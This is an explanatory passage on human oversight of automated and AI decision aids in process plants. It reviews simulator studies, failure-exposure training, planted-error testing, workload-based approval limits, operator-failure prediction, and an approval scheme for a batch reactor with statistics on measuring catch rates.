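Transparency means that a display continuously shows what the automation is doing and what effect it has, instead of explaining one recommendation at a time. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of interlocks, controllers, protections and automatic programs that acted on individual components, and the results supported the expected benefits for the crews. The benefits did not appear in the third, where automation took over the steps of a procedure and dedicated displays showed its activity.

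The third experiment differed in both the automation and its display, so the contrast doesn't show which one mattered. One plausible reason for the contrast is that an interlock's state is a single fact, such as "this valve can't open". A crew checking software that is working through a procedure has to compare the software's current step with the procedure and the state of the plant, which takes nearly as much effort as doing the step.

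The first two experiments are relevant to problems like the one at Nagoya, where the pilot was working against an autopilot mode. An AI that runs a start-up is closer to the third. A supplier who offers a screen showing the AI's planned actions as a safeguard should therefore have to show that crews catch more errors with it. Skraaning and Jamieson urge caution about extending the principle to such systems.

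### Training with failures

Trainers can let operators experience the software's failures before they rely on it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, using AutoCAMS, the spacecraft simulation described earlier. They warned 24 engineering students that the aid could fail. During training, half of the students also saw it miss two of ten faults, while the others saw it handle all ten correctly.

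In the test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly but missed the tenth. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last one.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The difference at the first missed fault is large, although the percentages correspond to only about eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. By the second missed fault, it had nearly disappeared. The first group seems to have learned from a single miss during the test what the others had learned in training. In an irreversible process, a real miss could destroy a reactor, so it is much better to learn this in a simulator.

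The training did not help the students catch wrong diagnoses. Overall, 74% of them made the wrong repair that the aid recommended, with no difference between the groups. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The students had learned that the aid could fail to report a fault, but they had not learned to doubt the diagnoses it gave.

An earlier companion experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse, according to Bahner and colleagues. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the plant more closely when the aid reported nothing. A training course therefore needs to include both false diagnoses and failures to report a fault. Even this won't catch every error, since a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had opened every reading that contradicted it.

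Experiencing the right kind of failure therefore seems to increase checking more than a warning alone does. But the test came soon after the training and lasted 100 minutes, so it doesn't show how often operators would need a refresher.

### Planted errors and drills

A plant can extend this training into ordinary work by inserting deliberate errors. The software occasionally makes a recommendation its designers know is wrong, and a separate lock blocks the action if the operator approves it. Operators then see errors often enough to have a reason to look for them. The 1993 flight experiment gives this some support, since people monitored better when the automation's reliability changed.

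Planted errors also let a plant measure the catch rate, which it can't get from approval logs. But operators may come to assume that any strange recommendation is a test and that approving it is harmless. They may also reject more good advice. A plant should therefore count needless rejections as well as catches, and treat both figures as valid only while the testing continues.

Drills without the AI also keep operators able to run the process by hand, a skill Bainbridge expected automation to erode. If the software saves $1,000 a shift, having each of five crews work one shift a month without it costs $5,000 a month, and manual running may add risk. Crews should rehearse the riskiest steps in a simulator.

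Drills are useful for measuring how long a crew takes to steady the process without the AI. If that takes 40 minutes and the process can pass its point of no return in 25, manual control is not a workable fallback, and the plant needs an automatic way to reach a safe state. A drill can't show whether operators notice wrong advice, because everyone knows that the AI is off.

### Limits on the number of approvals

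Checking competes with an operator's other tasks for attention, so a plant can also limit how many checks it requires. As with AI agents, it can start by letting easily reversible actions go ahead without approval. If the operator still has more requests than time, irreversible actions must wait for approval, because otherwise the limit would remove the check where it matters most.

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose adjusting which findings an AI sends to its operator according to the operator's workload. Their example is a submarine technician who reviews an AI's findings about possible cyber attacks while also operating combat systems. The software would estimate the workload from data the vessel already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, for example, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as a high load.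 As the load rose, the AI would handle more low-value findings itself and send the technician only the most important ones. It would log everything it handled for later audit.

The proposal treats the technician's workload and the vessel's exposure to attack as separate factors. When exposure rises, the software refers more findings to a person, even if that person is busy. A chemical plant would need the same distinction, because an upset increases both the operator's workload and the danger.

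Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that operators may start to approve everything as the AI takes on more. To counter this, they propose regularly requiring a person to review a sample of the findings. They describe their central claim, that the vessel's surroundings predict how well people review, as an untested hypothesis. The argument for some limit on the number of approvals is strong, but this work does not yet establish what that limit should be.

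### Predicting when an operator will fail

Support could also adapt to how the operator is coping, as Abbas and colleagues propose for the formaldehyde plant. Their software would use process readings, alarms and the operator's actions to predict whether the operator can handle the situation. It would then suggest either adjusting the controls by hand or letting the software take over part of the recovery.

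The prediction comes from a hidden Markov model, which estimates a state that nobody can observe directly, using signals that depend on that state. The model needs the probability that the state changes from one moment to the next and the probability of each signal in each state.

A small invented example shows the calculation. An operator is either coping or failing, and the software starts with a 10% probability of failing. Each minute, a coping operator has a 5% chance of starting to fail, and a failing one has a 90% chance of continuing to. Before any new evidence, the probability of failing in the next minute is

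0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%.

The operator then leaves several alarms unanswered, which happens in 60% of failing minutes and 10% of coping ones. The probability of failing becomes

(0.135 × 0.60) ÷ (0.135 × 0.60 + 0.865 × 0.10) = 48%.

A second minute like this raises it to 84%. The model therefore responds to a pattern rather than a single lapse, but it takes time.

The software offers to take control when it has just predicted that the operator is overloaded, and an overloaded operator is poorly placed to check the offer. The offer would also tend to come during alarm floods, where the Turin adviser showed the least benefit. It makes more sense to use such a prediction to call a colleague, hold back minor messages or move the plant to a safe state than to transfer a decision that commits the plant.

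Amazu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could identify wrong alarm responses from logged behaviour. They used records from 87 participants in the formaldehyde experiment, with three scenarios each. Their best model classified 89.5% of the runs correctly. It identified 77.8% of the runs that ended in error, and about 84% of the runs it flagged had ended in error.

These figures are less impressive than they look. About 72% of the runs contained no error, so a program that always predicted success would be right that often. The scenario alone also helps predict errors, because people rarely failed the first scenario and usually failed the third. Based on the model's own estimates of success, a rule that predicted an error in every run of scenario 3, and none elsewhere, would be right about 82% of the time. It would find about 78% of the errors, the same share as the model, but would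 raise more false flags.

The model also used totals from whole runs, such as the number of alarms that sounded. A high total can result from a wrong response, so the model classifies finished runs and gives no early warning. Each test used only about 82 runs, drawn repeatedly from the same small group of people. The researchers plan to develop models that update as events unfold.

Errors would also be rarer in a real plant. If one alarm response in 100 went wrong and the model performed as it did in the experiment, only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

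### An approval scheme for a batch plant

To combine the better-supported measures, a plant can first sort its actions by what a mistake would destroy and how much time there is to check. The table does this for an invented plant that runs the Cork recipe twice a day.

| Action | Worst result of a wrong action | Time to decide | Who decides | If the operator doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
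| Adjust the jacket temperature within narrow limits | Wasted steam | Hours | Software | The change goes ahead |
| Slow or stop the DECC feed | A lost batch | Minutes | Software or operator | The feed slows or stops |
| Quench the reaction | A lost batch | Seconds to minutes | Software or operator, with the safety instrumented system behind them | The quench goes ahead |
| Start the DECC feed | A destroyed reactor | Hours | Software and operator together | The feed stays off |
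| Restart the feed after an automatic stop | A destroyed reactor | Up to an hour | Software, operator and supervisor | The feed stays off |

Only the last two actions need approval, so the operator normally has two checks a day and enough time to do them properly. For each one, the operator reads the acetone tank level and both temperature probes, enters the numbers, and records whether the vessel is ready. The software then shows its recommendation and the assumptions behind it. If the operator's record and the software's recommendation both indicate that the vessel is ready, the feed can start. If they differ, the feed stays off until someone has found out why.

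The plant measures how often people catch errors at this step by planting 40 a year. In each test, the software reports that the vessel is ready before the acetone has been added, while a lock independent of the software holds the feed valve shut. The instruments still show true values. A false reading could mislead someone about a real hazard, so tests of faulty readings should be run in the simulator.

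If one genuine recommendation in 200 is wrong, each of five crews sharing the work would see a real error about once in 16 months. Adding planted errors raises this to one wrong recommendation about every six weeks. The tests cost $500 each, or $20,000 a year. If a wrong start costs $2 million, raising the catch rate by one percentage point would save about $73,000 a year.

Measuring the catch rate accurately takes time. The table shows its 95% confidence interval when operators catch half of the planted errors.

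| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time needed at 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30–70% | 6 months |
| 40 | 20 | 35–65% | 1 year |
| 100 | 50 | 40–60% | 2.5 years |
| 400 | 200 | 45–55% | 10 years |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tests. Whether 20 tests are enough depends on the decision. In the earlier $2 million example, the check paid for itself at a catch rate of about 15%, and the lower end of the first interval is well above that. But 20 tests can't show whether the rate has fallen from 60% to 40% since last year. Showing that the rate is above 90% would take 29 catches in a row.

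The results are also too sparse to rank crews. Each crew faces only eight planted errors a year, and a crew that catches four could have a true detection rate from about 22% to 78%. A manager who disciplined the lowest-scoring crew would mostly be punishing bad luck, and would give crews a reason to warn each other about the tests.

The type of planted error matters as much as the number. If operators can detect every test error from an independent reading, the plant may measure a catch rate of 90% even though operators miss most errors caused by a faulty sensor that both they and the software rely on. Half of the tests should therefore use the simulator to imitate a shared-sensor fault. If operators catch nine out of ten errors that an independent reading reveals but only one out of ten shared-sensor errors, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, even with only 20 tests.
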